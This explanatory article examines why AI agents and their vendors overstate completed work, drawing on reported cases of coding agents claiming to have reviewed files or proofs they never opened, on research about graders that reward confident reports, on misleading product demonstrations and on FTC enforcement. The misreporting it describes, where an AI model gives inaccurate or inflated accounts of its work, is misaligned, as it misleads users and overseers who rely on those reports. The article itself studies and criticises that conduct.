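# Incentives for AI Products to Overstate Task Completion

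## What it means for an AI product to overstate its work

An AI product overstates its work when it reports more work than it has done. The overstatement can be a sentence in a reply, a tick on a screen, a charge on an invoice or a line in an advertisement. The issue became more important in practice when companies began to sell agents, which are language models that carry out a task in steps by calling tools such as a file reader, a browser or a command line. Researchers disagree about how much overstatement comes from commercial incentives and how much from ordinary faults.

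In July 2026 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, described a typical case to the magazine Fortune (Nolan, *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, 2026). A user had asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to go through each of 80 files, flag the problems and fix what it could. Claude Code reported that all 80 were done and supplied a full report, but the user looked closer and found that it had opened only 11. The story is second-hand, and Nolan does not name the user or the version of the model, or print any record of the session.

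*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) describes a controlled experiment in which agents were asked to review sets of 100 to 519 files. The researchers compared what the agents reported with the files they had opened. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had to vet 240 mathematical proofs. It opened one, wrote that it had read all 240 in full, and missed all three errors the researchers had planted.

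### From request to final report

A product like Claude Code consists of a model, which produces text, and a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions, memory and stopping rules. The harness affects the work considerably. For example, Anthropic traced a period of forgetful and repetitive behaviour in Claude Code to a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, so the model kept working without a record of the reasons for its earlier decisions.

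Anthropic's developer documentation describes how the model and the harness work together. The user types a request, and the harness passes it to the model along with standing instructions and a list of tools. The model replies with text, a tool call, or both. A tool call is a structured request, for example to read a file. The model cannot open the file itself, so the harness opens it and adds the contents to the conversation. The model then replies to this longer conversation, and the cycle repeats until the model sends a reply with no tool call. The harness delivers that reply to the user as the final report.

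In the 80-file case, a complete run would have brought the contents of all 80 files into the conversation, with edits along the way. But the basic loop has no step that compares the work with the request. Anthropic's user guide *Loop engineering* says that Claude stops work on an ordinary request when it judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. Users can also cap turns or spending, and a run that hits the cap ends with an error. If the model stops after 11 files and writes that all 80 are done, the run ends normally and the harness labels the result a success.

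The evidence against such a report is in the transcript, the full record of the agent's messages, tool calls and results. Claude Code saves this record as a plain text file on the user's computer, according to Anthropic's guide to the program. Most users have little reason to open it. A single run can include dozens of tool calls, and companies sell agents partly on the promise that nobody needs to watch them.

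In February 2026, Anthropic also reduced what Claude Code shows by default during a run, replacing file names with a line such as "Read 3 files", as Sawers (2026) described in *Claude Code hid file-access data*. Boris Cherny, of the Claude Code team, said in an online discussion that longer runs were filling the terminal with too much output, and pointed users to a setting that restored the names. Several replied that a count alone gave them no way to tell whether the agent was looking in the right place.

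Users also leave most execution decisions to the agent. Anthropic analysed Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, which include what counts as done, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run. Someone who asks for a review of 80 files has decided what "done" means, but has left to the agent nearly everything that would show whether the review happened, and mainly gets back a final report.

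Checking the transcript also takes care. An agent can pass part of a job to subagents, which work in separate conversations and return only a summary. The main conversation doesn't include the subagents' file reads, so a user who checked only that conversation would count too few. Smyth and colleagues gathered the subagents' records before counting. It is not known whether Russell's user did the same, which affects how far the figure of 11 can be trusted.

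### The model, the product and the company

The false statement about the 80 files came from the model, but an overstatement can also come from the product around the model or from the company that sells the product.

Anthropic's developer documentation includes a sample program that runs an agent to fix failing tests. When the run ends successfully, the program displays "Done:" followed by the agent's summary and the cost. If the 80-file job had gone through that program, it would have displayed "Done:" before a false summary. A programmer wrote the word into the code before any run began, and the program prints it because the loop has ended, but the user will probably take it to mean that the job is complete.

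Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined agents that record either "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish a task. Under two of the four harness designs, the agents recorded "success" every time they finished, whatever the outcome. Under the other two, the same families of models sometimes recorded "fail". Advani excluded the first two designs from the count of false reports because a status that never varies carries no information about the work.

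Anthropic charges for its automated code review by the token, the unit of text that a model processes, and the company's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* gives an average of $15 to $25 per review. If the model opened 11 files but claimed to have reviewed 80, a bill for the tokens it used would still be accurate, while a bill for 80 reviewed files would charge the customer for work the model hadn't done.

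A company's own description of its product can also be an overstatement. As Nolan sums up the industry's pitch, agents can write and ship code overnight, clear a backlog of files while staff sleep, and run whole workflows without anyone watching. That pitch is overstated if the product tends to stop at file 11. People choose and approve these words, and they choose the wording of a display almost as directly. But nobody at Anthropic wrote the sentence about the 80 files, so explaining it requires explaining how the model came to produce it.

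### Overclaim, omission and false success

Small changes to the 80-file case separate several kinds of report that people tend to lump together.

An overclaim is an explicit statement in an agent's final report that its own transcript contradicts. For example, an agent might open 11 files and report, "I went through all 80 files." Smyth and colleagues apply a lenient test, which covers less than what most people would call exaggerating. They count a file as opened if a single line unique to it reached the model, so an agent that read only the top of every file and claimed to have read them all in full would pass. In one run, GPT-5.6-sol, an OpenAI model, opened all 240 proofs and found all three planted errors, but took in only 57% of the lines. Its statement that it had read all 240 does not count as an overclaim.

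Suppose the agent opens the same 11 files and writes "I reviewed the project and fixed the four most serious bugs." Every word may be true, but the user will still assume that the review covered 80 files. An omission like this leaves a gap in the work undisclosed without stating a falsehood. In a real example, GPT-5.6-terra, another OpenAI model, reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments program. That was true, but compiling a file does not show the model its contents, and the agent had opened only 136.

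It can be hard to tell an omission from an overclaim. Smyth and colleagues had a language model classify the reports from 774 incomplete reviews, judging each report eight times. The verdicts differed on 69 reports, and for 43 of those they differed over whether the report had claimed full coverage or had only failed to mention the gap.

False success occurs when an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the system it was meant to change contradicts the claim. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* similarly separates the transcript from the outcome. An agent may write "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In one of Advani's examples, an airline agent tells a customer it has processed a $686 refund, but the database has no record of one.

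In the 80-file case, false success would mean that the agent announced its fixes but left the files on disk unchanged. A user of Antigravity, Google's coding agent, reported something very similar in May 2026. According to *Antigravity bug* (2026), the product displayed a set of new files, the user clicked "Accept all", and the agent announced a working implementation with passing tests. The user then checked the disk and found none of the files. This is one user's account. The agent later attributed the failure to a "simulated success loop", but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence about the cause.

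A report can be both an overclaim and a false success, as when an agent announces fixes but its transcript contains no edits. Either can also occur without the other. If a faulty tool returns "saved" without saving anything, an agent that reports the file as saved has reported a false success, but it hasn't overclaimed, because its transcript supports the report. If an agent says it read all 80 files in a project but left 69 unopened, it has overclaimed even if those 69 contain no bugs and the project ends up exactly as the user wanted, and someone who tested only the finished code would not notice.

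An honest report on the same work might read: "I opened 11 of the 80 files and fixed the problems I found. I have not looked at the other 69." The user then knows where to look next, even though the work is no more complete. Smyth and colleagues call this an admission. In their best example, Claude Opus 5 read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, reported that number, and described 113 unread proofs as "the main gap in what I'm telling you". It caught two of the three planted errors.

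None of these definitions requires an intent to deceive. Each compares a report with a request, a transcript or the state of a system, and the result is the same whether the cause was a learned habit, a hallucination or a bug in the harness. Descriptions of the problem often assume intent. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, told Nolan that recent models show a greater propensity to "cheat, lie, and scheme". OpenAI was more careful when it acknowledged that its Codex agent sometimes claimed to have finished extremely difficult or impossible tasks, in one instance a change to code that did not exist. The company warned that users might believe critical steps were complete, but did not attribute a motive to the agent.

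### How revenue could lead to a false report

Financial incentives could affect a model's reports through training, even though no person writes those reports. The model first learns from a large body of text. Developers then shape its behaviour with examples and rewards, a stage called post-training. When they use rewards, the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a person, a program or another model. A grader that reads only the final report will give "all 80 done" the same score whether the agent opened 80 files or 11, and it may well give a lower score to an agent that admits it left 69 unread. A program that counts the files opened would distinguish the two cases. Smyth and colleagues suggest that grading based only on the final report might explain their results, but they did not test this. They add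 that training often gives one score to a whole attempt, so a false closing statement can earn the same reward as the good work before it.

Revenue could then lead to a false report in three ways. The most direct is design, where people build the overstatement into the product or its marketing. For instance, a product might show a green tick whenever the agent stops, even if the task is unfinished, because customers who see the tick are more likely to renew. The people responsible may know that the tick misleads, or may never have asked what it means.

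Training is a less visible route to overstatement. A company that lives on subscriptions wants users to approve of its model, and it may train the model on their ratings. Users who cannot see the 69 unopened files will tend to rate the confident report above the candid one. Costs can also influence training. Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that human graders favoured longer answers because they looked more thorough. Long answers are expensive, so developers pushed models towards brevity, and a model pushed too far starts to do less than the user asked. Bengio likewise said that developers train models to economise on computation "for obvious economic reasons". Both are expert opinions given in interviews, without supporting measurements. Pressure to save computation could lead an agent to stop at file 11, but it gives the agent no reason to claim that it had done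 all 80, so the false claim must have another incentive behind it.

The last route is market selection, which works even if no company designs or trains for overstatement. Suppose two firms' agents each open 11 files, but one reports 11 and the other reports 80. If buyers cannot tell the difference, the second product looks far more capable for the same price, so it wins the contracts. Competitors then copy it and overstatement spreads, even if nobody at either firm has noticed the false reports. This depends on buyers not checking. Russell's user did check, and enough customers like that would drive the second product out of the market.

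## When overstating pays: selling work the buyer cannot easily check

Whether customers catch a false report depends largely on how hard the work is to check, and economists sort goods partly by that difficulty. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives petrol as an example of an ordinary good, whose qualities everyone knows. Clothes are a search good, which buyers inspect before paying, and wine is an experience good, which they can judge after drinking it. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge cheaply even after receiving it. Repairs are the usual example.

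Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, trace fraud in these markets to two conditions: the seller knows more than the buyer about what the buyer needs, and diagnosis and repair are cheaper when one person does both. So the mechanic who diagnoses your car also profits from fixing it. An AI agent is in a similar position because it works out what a job requires, does the job and then reports on it.

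### The mechanic's three abuses

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) opens with the common advice that car owners should ask for the old part when a mechanic replaces one. The old part is evidence that the mechanic replaced it, and an owner who knows about cars can also see whether it needed replacing.

*Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) uses a leaking cooler to illustrate three abuses by sellers. In undertreatment, the mechanic replaces only the gasket when the whole cooler needs replacing, and the leak returns within days. In overtreatment, the mechanic fits a new cooler when a gasket would have been enough. In overcharging, the mechanic fits a gasket and bills for a cooler.

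An agent that opens only 11 of the 80 files it was asked to review has undertreated the customer. If the company bills for 80 reviewed files, it has also overcharged. An agent that rewrites a whole module to fix a one-line bug has overtreated the customer, which brings in more money if the customer pays by the token. A false claim of completion hides undertreatment and makes an overcharge look justified. Overtreatment doesn't require a false claim, since an agent can do far too much work and report all of it accurately.

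Unlike a dishonest mechanic, an AI agent earns no money from what it reports. The economic incentives are those of the company that sells the agent, and they affect the agent's reports only through design, training or competition between products.

Which abuse is profitable depends on what the buyer can observe. Suppose a car owner pays only if the car runs afterwards, but cannot see what the mechanic did. Dulleck and Kerschbamer point out that a dishonest mechanic will then do the small repair and bill for the large one, since doing the large repair would cost more and bring in nothing extra. If the owner can see which parts the mechanic replaced, but not whether they needed replacing, the profitable abuse is overtreatment, which means doing unnecessary repairs. Economists call it liability when the buyer pays only for a working result, and verifiability when the buyer can see what work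 was done. For a coding agent, a rule that the customer pays only if independent tests pass works like liability, and a transcript that the customer reads works like verifiability. Someone who asks for a review of 80 files and reads only the final report has neither protection.

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) describes the standard laboratory version of this market, in which four sellers compete for four buyers. On average, half of the buyers have a big problem and half a small one, and a solution is worth 10 to either. A thorough treatment costs the seller 6 and solves either problem, while a cheap one costs 2 and solves only the small one. If buyers have no protection, a self-interested seller always gives the cheap treatment and charges the thorough price. Buyers expect this and will pay no more than 3. In theory, the eight players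 then earn 12 in total, half of the 24 they would earn under either liability or verifiability, even though no buyer is fooled.

Real sellers respond to what customers seem to know. In a field experiment that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review, researchers posing as passengers took 348 taxi rides in Athens. Drivers took passengers who seemed not to know the city on detours about twice as long as those for locals. Seeming not to know the tariff system raised the rate of overcharging from 6% to 22%. Sellers also respond to who pays. Computer repair shops in Austria charged about €70 on average, but over 80% more when the customer mentioned that insurance would cover the bill. Something similar may apply to AI tools that an employer buys, because the employee who reads the final report doesn't pay for the work.

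### A simple retention model

Many AI products depend on subscriptions or repeat use, so the seller cares whether a customer stays. Suppose an agent has failed to finish a job, and the product can either report the failure or claim success. Let H be the probability that the customer stays after a report of failure, U the probability after a false claim of success that the customer doesn't catch, and C the probability after one that the customer does catch. Let d be the probability that the customer catches a false claim.

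A false report then keeps the customer with probability (1 − d)U + dC. This is greater than H, so that overstating raises retention, when

d < (U − H) / (U − C).

The fraction is the retention the seller gains by hiding the failure, divided by the retention it loses if the customer finds out.

Suppose a product keeps 95% of its customers when an overstatement goes unnoticed (U), 85% when it reports honestly (H), and 50% when an overstatement is caught (C). Overstating then keeps more customers than honesty only if they catch fewer than about 22% of false reports (0.10 / 0.45). If they catch 10%, overstating keeps 90.5% of customers. If they catch 40%, it keeps 77%, so honest reporting is better for business.

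The model leaves out the option of finishing the job, which would usually beat both kinds of report. It applies when the agent can't finish, or when finishing would cost the company more than it is worth. A company that tests two versions of a product and keeps the one with better retention could end up with the version that makes false reports, even if nobody did this calculation or read the reports.

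**The difficulty of checking** mainly affects d. Suppose a user picks files at random and searches the transcript to see whether the agent opened them. If the agent skipped 69 of 80 files, a single search has an 86% chance of exposing it. If it skipped only four, five searches would find one of them about 23% of the time, which is almost exactly the threshold above. A user who finds four skipped files will probably also be less annoyed than one who finds 69, which raises C and makes overstating even safer. So even light checking makes gross overstatement too risky, but small overstatements can still be worthwhile. Many jobs are also harder to spot-check than this one. To find out whether a market analysis considered the right evidence, the customer may have to redo much of the analysis.

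**Repeat purchase** discourages overstating less than one might expect, because if every job carries the same odds, the seller faces the same comparison each time. After ten failed jobs with d at 10%, the seller that overstates has kept about 37% of its customers and the honest one about 20%. Repetition favours honesty when customers learn from it, for example by checking everything after one bad experience, or when old failures come to light before the next renewal. A bug that the agent should have caught may surface months later, but the customer has to connect it with a forgotten review.

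**Switching costs** can raise or lower the threshold. A company that has built its systems around one agent will find it hard to leave even after catching a false report. If C rises to 0.80 and nothing else changes, the threshold rises to 67%. But that customer will also put up with more failures that are honestly reported. If H also rises to 0.92, the threshold falls to 20%, slightly below where it started.

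Exposed false reports can also hurt the seller's **reputation** with other customers. If each one loses the seller an average of 0.55 of another customer, the denominator grows from 0.45 to 1.00 and the threshold drops to 10%. A reputation for candour could matter even more, lowering the threshold to about 4% if customers value an honest report of failure enough to raise H to 0.93. But an admission of failure looks worse when every competing product claims success. If that lowers H to 0.70, overstating pays until customers catch more than half of the false reports.

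### Training for an audience that cannot check

The experiment in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) comes close to setting d at zero. El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write competing sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronics. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 customers with different personalities. These customers saw the pitches but not the original descriptions, so they had little way of knowing if a pitch was false. El and Zou then trained each model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the customers' comments. GPT-4o then compared new pitches with the product descriptions and flagged any misrepresentation.

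Before training, the pitch for one product, a protective watch case, did not mention the material. After training with comments, the pitch described the case as "soft and flexible silicone", which appears nowhere in the product description. The prompts included an instruction to stay truthful.

The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. These figures come from different training methods, and the 14.0% is a relative increase on a small base. With the comments method, Llama's pitches won about 56% of contests against its untrained version, and the share GPT-4o flagged as misleading rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches across 1,024 products. Three rounds of flagging on the untrained model gave rates from 1.76% to 2.54%, a wider spread than that increase. The rise was clearer with a second simulated audience, built from traits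 such as age and income, where the rate went from 2.44% to 3.58%.

The link between deception and success is also inconsistent. Under the simpler method, Qwen's misrepresentation rate rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, but its pitches sold hardly any better. When the models wrote social media posts about news stories, Qwen's disinformation rate nearly tripled, while Llama's fell by more than a quarter.

The commercial gain carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons. El and Zou note that real users might also penalise fabricated claims, because they can draw on outside knowledge. Their models were writing advertisements, not reporting on their own work. The experiment is modest evidence that training on the approval of people who can't check claims makes false ones somewhat more common.

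### Will customers correct the problem?

There is a good argument that the market should correct overstatement. Customers tend to discover unfinished work, particularly in software, where things visibly break. They then leave and warn others, and a company that fixes the problem wins their business. In the model, d is higher than it looks and C is low.

Emons (1997), in *Credence Goods and Fraudulent Experts*, showed that credence-goods markets can reach equilibria without fraud. Dulleck and Kerschbamer found that competition can keep sellers honest if customers are alike, they go ahead with the work once the seller has diagnosed the problem, and either liability or verifiability holds. When customers can verify the treatment, for example, sellers set prices that earn them the same profit on every repair, so they have no reason to recommend the wrong one. But Dulleck and Kerschbamer also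 observed that every earlier paper on credence goods had assumed liability or verifiability. The reassuring results therefore assume some of the protection that a user who reads only the final report lacks.

Garages may still cheat customers who refuse to pay unless the repair works. Chiu and Karni modelled two competing garages with such customers, where the garages have queues of different lengths and the customers differ in how much they mind waiting or seeking a second opinion. Their model has no equilibrium without fraud. Evidence from actual garages is more encouraging. Rasch and Waibel (2015) used inspections by the German Automobile Association and found less overcharging where competition was stronger and garages were more competent. Garages that were in financial trouble or cared little about their reputation had more incentive to overcharge.

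Erlei and Meub had copies of GPT-5.1 play 16 rounds of the market game described earlier, as both buyers and sellers. Sellers with no stated objective chose to undertreat 99.8% of big problems when buyers could not recognise sellers from one round to the next, and 87% when they could. In an earlier experiment with human players, the figures were 73% and 64%. Competition led sellers to cut prices over the first few rounds but did little to reduce undertreatment. Buyers entered the market once prices were low enough, without working out what those prices encouraged sellers to do.

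Letting buyers recognise sellers had mixed effects. With the default sellers, it raised buyers' total earnings from 103 to 184. With sellers instructed to maximise their own payoff, it cut those earnings from 160 to 55, well below the 102 buyers would have earned by staying out of the market. Changing the sellers' instructions made a much bigger difference. Sellers instructed to care only about fairness undertreated less than 5% of big problems. The experiment tested one model in an abstract game whose rules permit cheating, so it doesn't show how often a working agent would misreport its own work. It is better evidence about buyers, and suggests that AI agents may be poor at punishing dishonest sellers if companies delegate purchasing to them.

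*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports a possible remedy from markets with human buyers. In one set of markets, human sellers could hand their decisions to a language model and choose its objective. Many told it to maximise the combined payoff of buyer and seller. When buyers could see that objective, these sellers took business from the selfish ones and the market became much more efficient, but the gain disappeared when the objective was hidden. A company selling a real agent would have to convince customers that its disclosure was true, and Erlei suggests this may take regulation.

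In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research made a forecast about market pressure after finding that Anthropic's models often oversold unfinished work. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, he gave about a 70% chance that within a year this overselling would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would virtually disappear. The forecast covers tasks as demanding for future models as his were for the models of the time. He was more confident that agents would stop quitting early for no good reason than that they would stop overselling their work.

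Part of the reason for optimism is that AI companies use their own products. They want agents to automate their research, and an agent that misreports an experiment wastes their time too. But Greenblatt doubted that commercial pressure alone would fix the problem on work that is hard to check. A company might collect good training data for the easily verified tasks it cares about most and see little improvement elsewhere. He thought similar behaviour was very likely to persist on tasks where experts often disagree, no program can test the answer, and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work. On such tasks d is low for everyone, including the company, which has to notice the problem before it can fix it.

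## Demonstrations, launch claims and advertising

A customer who has bought an agent can at least read its transcripts, but someone deciding whether to buy usually sees only what the seller chooses to show, often a short video. In the retention model, d is close to zero at this stage because the agent has not yet done any work the customer could check.

### How a demonstration can overstate

Suppose a company films its agent building a booking website for a hotel. The staff choose this job because the model's training data included thousands of hotel websites and this hotel has no old reservation system to connect to. They run the agent 22 times and keep the best recording. If the agent succeeds one time in ten, the company has about a 90% chance of recording at least one success.

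An editor then cuts five hours of footage to two minutes, removing the waiting and the hour in which the agent broke the calendar and repaired it. The editor also removes the moments when an engineer typed in a missing password and told the agent which of two software libraries to use. The video ends on an attractive home page, before anyone has tried to book a room.

Every frame of the film is genuine, but viewers will probably conclude that the agent can build a site for most hotels in minutes, without help, and that the site takes bookings. The film can mislead by omission, as an agent's final report can.

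Some of these choices are reasonable. Few viewers would watch five hours of typing, and engineers learn something from seeing a system at its best. A caption such as "Best of 22 runs; took five hours with two human interventions; bookings not tested" would fix most of the problem.

### Gemini, Devin and nate

Google introduced its Gemini models in December 2023 with a video in which a person draws, shuffles cups and makes hand gestures while a voice comments, apparently live. At one point the person silently makes three gestures and the voice recognises rock, paper, scissors. Google's developer post *How it's Made* (2023) showed that the team had actually sent the model three still photographs, with a typed question and a hint that the pictures showed a game.

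A note under the video disclosed that Google had shortened the answers and reduced the delays, but viewers had to look elsewhere to learn about the photographs and the hint. After Bloomberg reported the discrepancy, Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's technical leads, replied that the prompts and outputs were real, though shortened, and that the video illustrated what products built with Gemini could look like. The model did recognise the game, but a person had already picked out the three moments that mattered, which is a large part of following a live scene.

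When the start-up Cognition launched its coding agent Devin in March 2024, it announced that Devin had "even completed real jobs on Upwork", a freelancing site. In the accompanying video, Devin got a road-damage detection model running. Carl Brown, a software developer, compared the video with the original job advertisement. The customer had asked for detailed instructions for running the model on an Amazon cloud server, and Brown found no sign that Devin had delivered them. Some of the errors Devin fixed were in code it had written itself. Timestamps on the screen spanned more than six hours, while Brown did the job in about 36 minutes.

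Getting unfamiliar research code to run was impressive for an agent in early 2024, but it wasn't the job the customer had advertised. Cognition's technical report from the same month is far more informative than the video. In its tests, Devin resolved 79 of 570 real software problems, or about 14%. A system with that success rate still produces plenty of successes to film.

Hidden human help is the hardest of these practices to detect from outside. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app nate, with defrauding investors of more than $40 million. Saniger had told them that the app's AI completed online purchases by itself. Prosecutors allege that the automation rate was effectively zero and that workers in the Philippines made the purchases by hand. Customers received their goods, so the alleged deception was about who had done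 the work.

### Cursor's browser

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, ran a much larger demonstration in January 2026. Its engineer Wilson Lin set hundreds of agents to work on a single project. "Planner" agents created tasks, "worker" agents carried them out, and a "judge" agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Lin wrote in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that the agents had spent close to a week building a web browser "from scratch" and had produced over a million lines of code. Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, announced on social media, "We built a browser with GPT-5.2 in Cursor." He said the browser "kind of works" and includes a custom engine for JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive.

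Lin's post gave different kinds of evidence for different projects. The agents had also converted part of Cursor's own code from one framework to another, and Lin reported that the result passed the company's automated checks but still needed careful review. Another agent's work on video rendering was about to go into a product. For the browser, Lin gave a line count, a picture and a link to the code, but did not say whether the code compiled, meaning whether a computer could turn it into a working program. The line count didn't show that the browser worked, since a broken browser can also have a million lines of code.

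Because Cursor had published the code, outsiders could try it. Within days, the blog post *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (2026) pointed out that the project's automated checks were failing, that people who tried to build the browser reported dozens of compiler errors, and that recent changes had been merged despite failed checks. The critic argued that anyone who claims to have built a browser should at least be able to show it compiling and loading a basic page.

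Cursor then met that standard. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a note with the same title as Lin's post, the developer and blogger Willison (2026) also described failing checks and missing instructions at launch. Cursor added the instructions, and Willison used them to get the browser running.

Lin answered many of the remaining questions about the browser, FastRender, in an interview with Willison (2026), *Wilson Lin on FastRender*. FastRender loaded Wikipedia, CNN and GitHub slowly but usably. JavaScript was switched off because the engine was unfinished and an agent had decided to disable it. The agents also used outside code, including a library that handles two of the main ways of laying out a page. Lin had never told them which parts to write themselves, and said the library was being removed in a new experiment.

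The compiler errors were partly a deliberate trade-off. About 2,000 agents worked at once at the peak, and Lin thought that requiring every change to compile would hold them all up. The system therefore tolerated small errors, which other agents usually fixed a few changes later. That is a defensible way to run an experiment, but whether a visitor could build the browser depended on when they downloaded it. Lin also said that Cursor used FastRender to study how agents work together and never intended it as production software.

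Cursor's agents had built a substantial and partly working browser, but the launch exaggerated how finished and original it was. A week after the critical blog post, Fortune (2026) reported that the answer to Cursor's research question, whether agents could work together for days without drifting off the task, was "mostly yes". The evidence for that was much better than the evidence for a finished browser, but readers could easily mistake evidence of sustained work for evidence of a finished product.

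### Why the first impression pays

A launch draws more attention than anything the company later publishes about the product, and corrections reach fewer people. Companies also race to announce first. A firm that waits six months to test its agent properly may find that a rival has already claimed the same ability with less evidence.

Investors often make decisions around the time of a launch. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose about 5% the day after the Gemini launch. Cognition raised $175 million at a valuation of $2 billion within weeks of introducing Devin. It is unclear whether the videos influenced investors in either case, since Google published strong test results alongside its video and Cognition's investors could try Devin themselves. The link is more direct in the nate case, because prosecutors allege that the false claim about automation persuaded investors.

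The retention model also fits investors less well than subscribers. A subscriber who catches a false claim can cancel the next month, but an investor in a private company has already handed over the money, usually can't sell the shares easily, and may not want to publicise the problem. The investment can also pay for the engineering that makes the claim true, so a founder may see an exaggerated demonstration as a forecast. AI is developing fast enough that such forecasts are sometimes right.

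Publishing the code, as Cursor did, counters the incentive to overstate because outsiders can quickly spot weak claims. Most companies selling agents don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't check the claims until they get access to the product.

### Air AI and the law on advertising

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The ban covers omissions as well as false statements if they mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. A selectively edited video could therefore break the law even if everything it shows happened.

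The FTC's clearest case about an AI agent is against Air AI, which sold a "conversational AI" for sales and customer service calls. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgments, and Other Relief*, filed in August 2025, the company and its owners took roughly $19 million from entrepreneurs and small businesses. A package of coaching and software called the Access Card cost $15,000 to $30,000, and licences to resell the agent typically cost $25,000 to $100,000.

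Air AI claimed its agent could hold phone conversations of 10 to 40 minutes with "infinite memory" and "perfect recall", take actions across more than 5,000 applications, and do "the entire job of a full time agent" without training or management. A marketing slide compared it with a human sales representative, who takes holidays, burns out and needs months to get up to speed.

The FTC alleged that the agent often could not place outbound calls, schedule appointments, record email addresses or answer questions accurately. Customers had to script an answer to every question callers might ask. One licence holder spent months preparing an agent to answer questions about a building company's floor plans. The agent read aloud parts of its script that were meant to be private, hung up moments after people answered and invented answers when the script ran out. The licence holder gave up on showing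 the agent to the building company. Some Access Card buyers never received the agent at all.

The FTC gave more weight to Air AI's separate earnings claims. Its salespeople said one licence holder had made $450,000 in 30 days. A marketing video promised $1 million a month to anyone who referred a business large enough to use 12,000 of the AI representatives. Contracts guaranteed Access Card buyers a full refund if they did not make back double the price within six months, but the FTC alleged that Air AI rarely paid.

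The four counts reflect that emphasis. Count I covers earnings and Count II covers refunds, both directly under Section 5. Count IV, under a rule on business opportunities, covers earnings and refunds again, along with documents the company had failed to provide. Only Count III covers the agent's performance, alongside refunds and earnings. It rests on a rule about telephone sales and applies only to the Access Cards. The people who bought licences to resell the agent had no count about whether it worked.

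The FTC probably had practical reasons for this. Bank records can show whether a customer made $450,000, but people can dispute what "the entire job of a full time agent" includes. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) still drew attention to the claims about autonomy and replacing staff. Earlier that month, it had suggested that the agency might turn to AI agents and promises of smaller payrolls.

The two sides settled in March 2026, so no court ruled on what the agent could do. The FTC announced a judgment of $18 million but suspended most of it because the company and its owners could not pay. They owe $50,000, about 0.25% of what the FTC said they had taken. The settlement also bans them from selling business opportunities and from making false claims about any goods or services.

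### Claims without tests

The FTC can object to a company's claim about an AI product because the company lacked evidence for it, without having to show that the product failed at a particular job. DoNotPay advertised its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC (2025) alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed at the level of a human lawyer, and had hired no lawyers to check the quality of its legal features.

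DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 to settle the FTC's claims and to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It may not advertise that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has sufficient evidence. The company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

Workado allegedly advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98.3% accurate, although its internal tests showed the tool was right only 53.2% of the time on non-academic writing. Mufarrige (2026) summarised the allegations in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, as director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau. A company would be in a very similar position if it advertised that its agent finished nearly every job while its own tests showed it finishing half.

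In another case, the product did not do the advertised work at all. DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, describes "Active Listening", an advertising service that supposedly used AI to target people based on conversations picked up by their smart devices. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that the sellers were reselling email lists at a large markup. The businesses that bought it had little way of knowing this, since an advertisement looks the same however the seller chose its recipients.

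DiResta also notes that the agency has become more reluctant to act against AI tools themselves. In December 2025 it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews, on the grounds that the tool was not unlawful just because users might deceive people with it. The agency still pursues false claims about what a product can do.

### Does the law cover an agent's own report?

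All these cases concern claims companies made to sell something. When Air AI's agent invented answers, the FTC treated them as evidence that the advertising was false, not as deceptive acts in their own right. The agency does not appear to have brought a case over an agent that falsely reported to its user that it had finished its work.

The FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (July 2026) comes closer to that question, though the FTC wrote it for a different purpose. It sets out how the ban on deception might apply to companies that market AI systems. The FTC's announcement (2026) focused on companies that distort outputs for undisclosed ideological ends, and on state laws that might push them to do so. According to the law firm BCLP (2026), the statement does not ban ideological steering outright but stresses the need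 to tell consumers about it.

The argument applies beyond ideology. As DiResta explains it, companies have marketed AI systems as tools designed to produce the best output possible, so customers reasonably expect accuracy to be the aim. A wrong output does not by itself break the law, but a company may deceive its customers if it misstates how often outputs are wrong, or if the errors result from a decision to put another goal ahead of what users expect. It can protect itself by disclosing that goal prominently rather than burying it in the terms of service.

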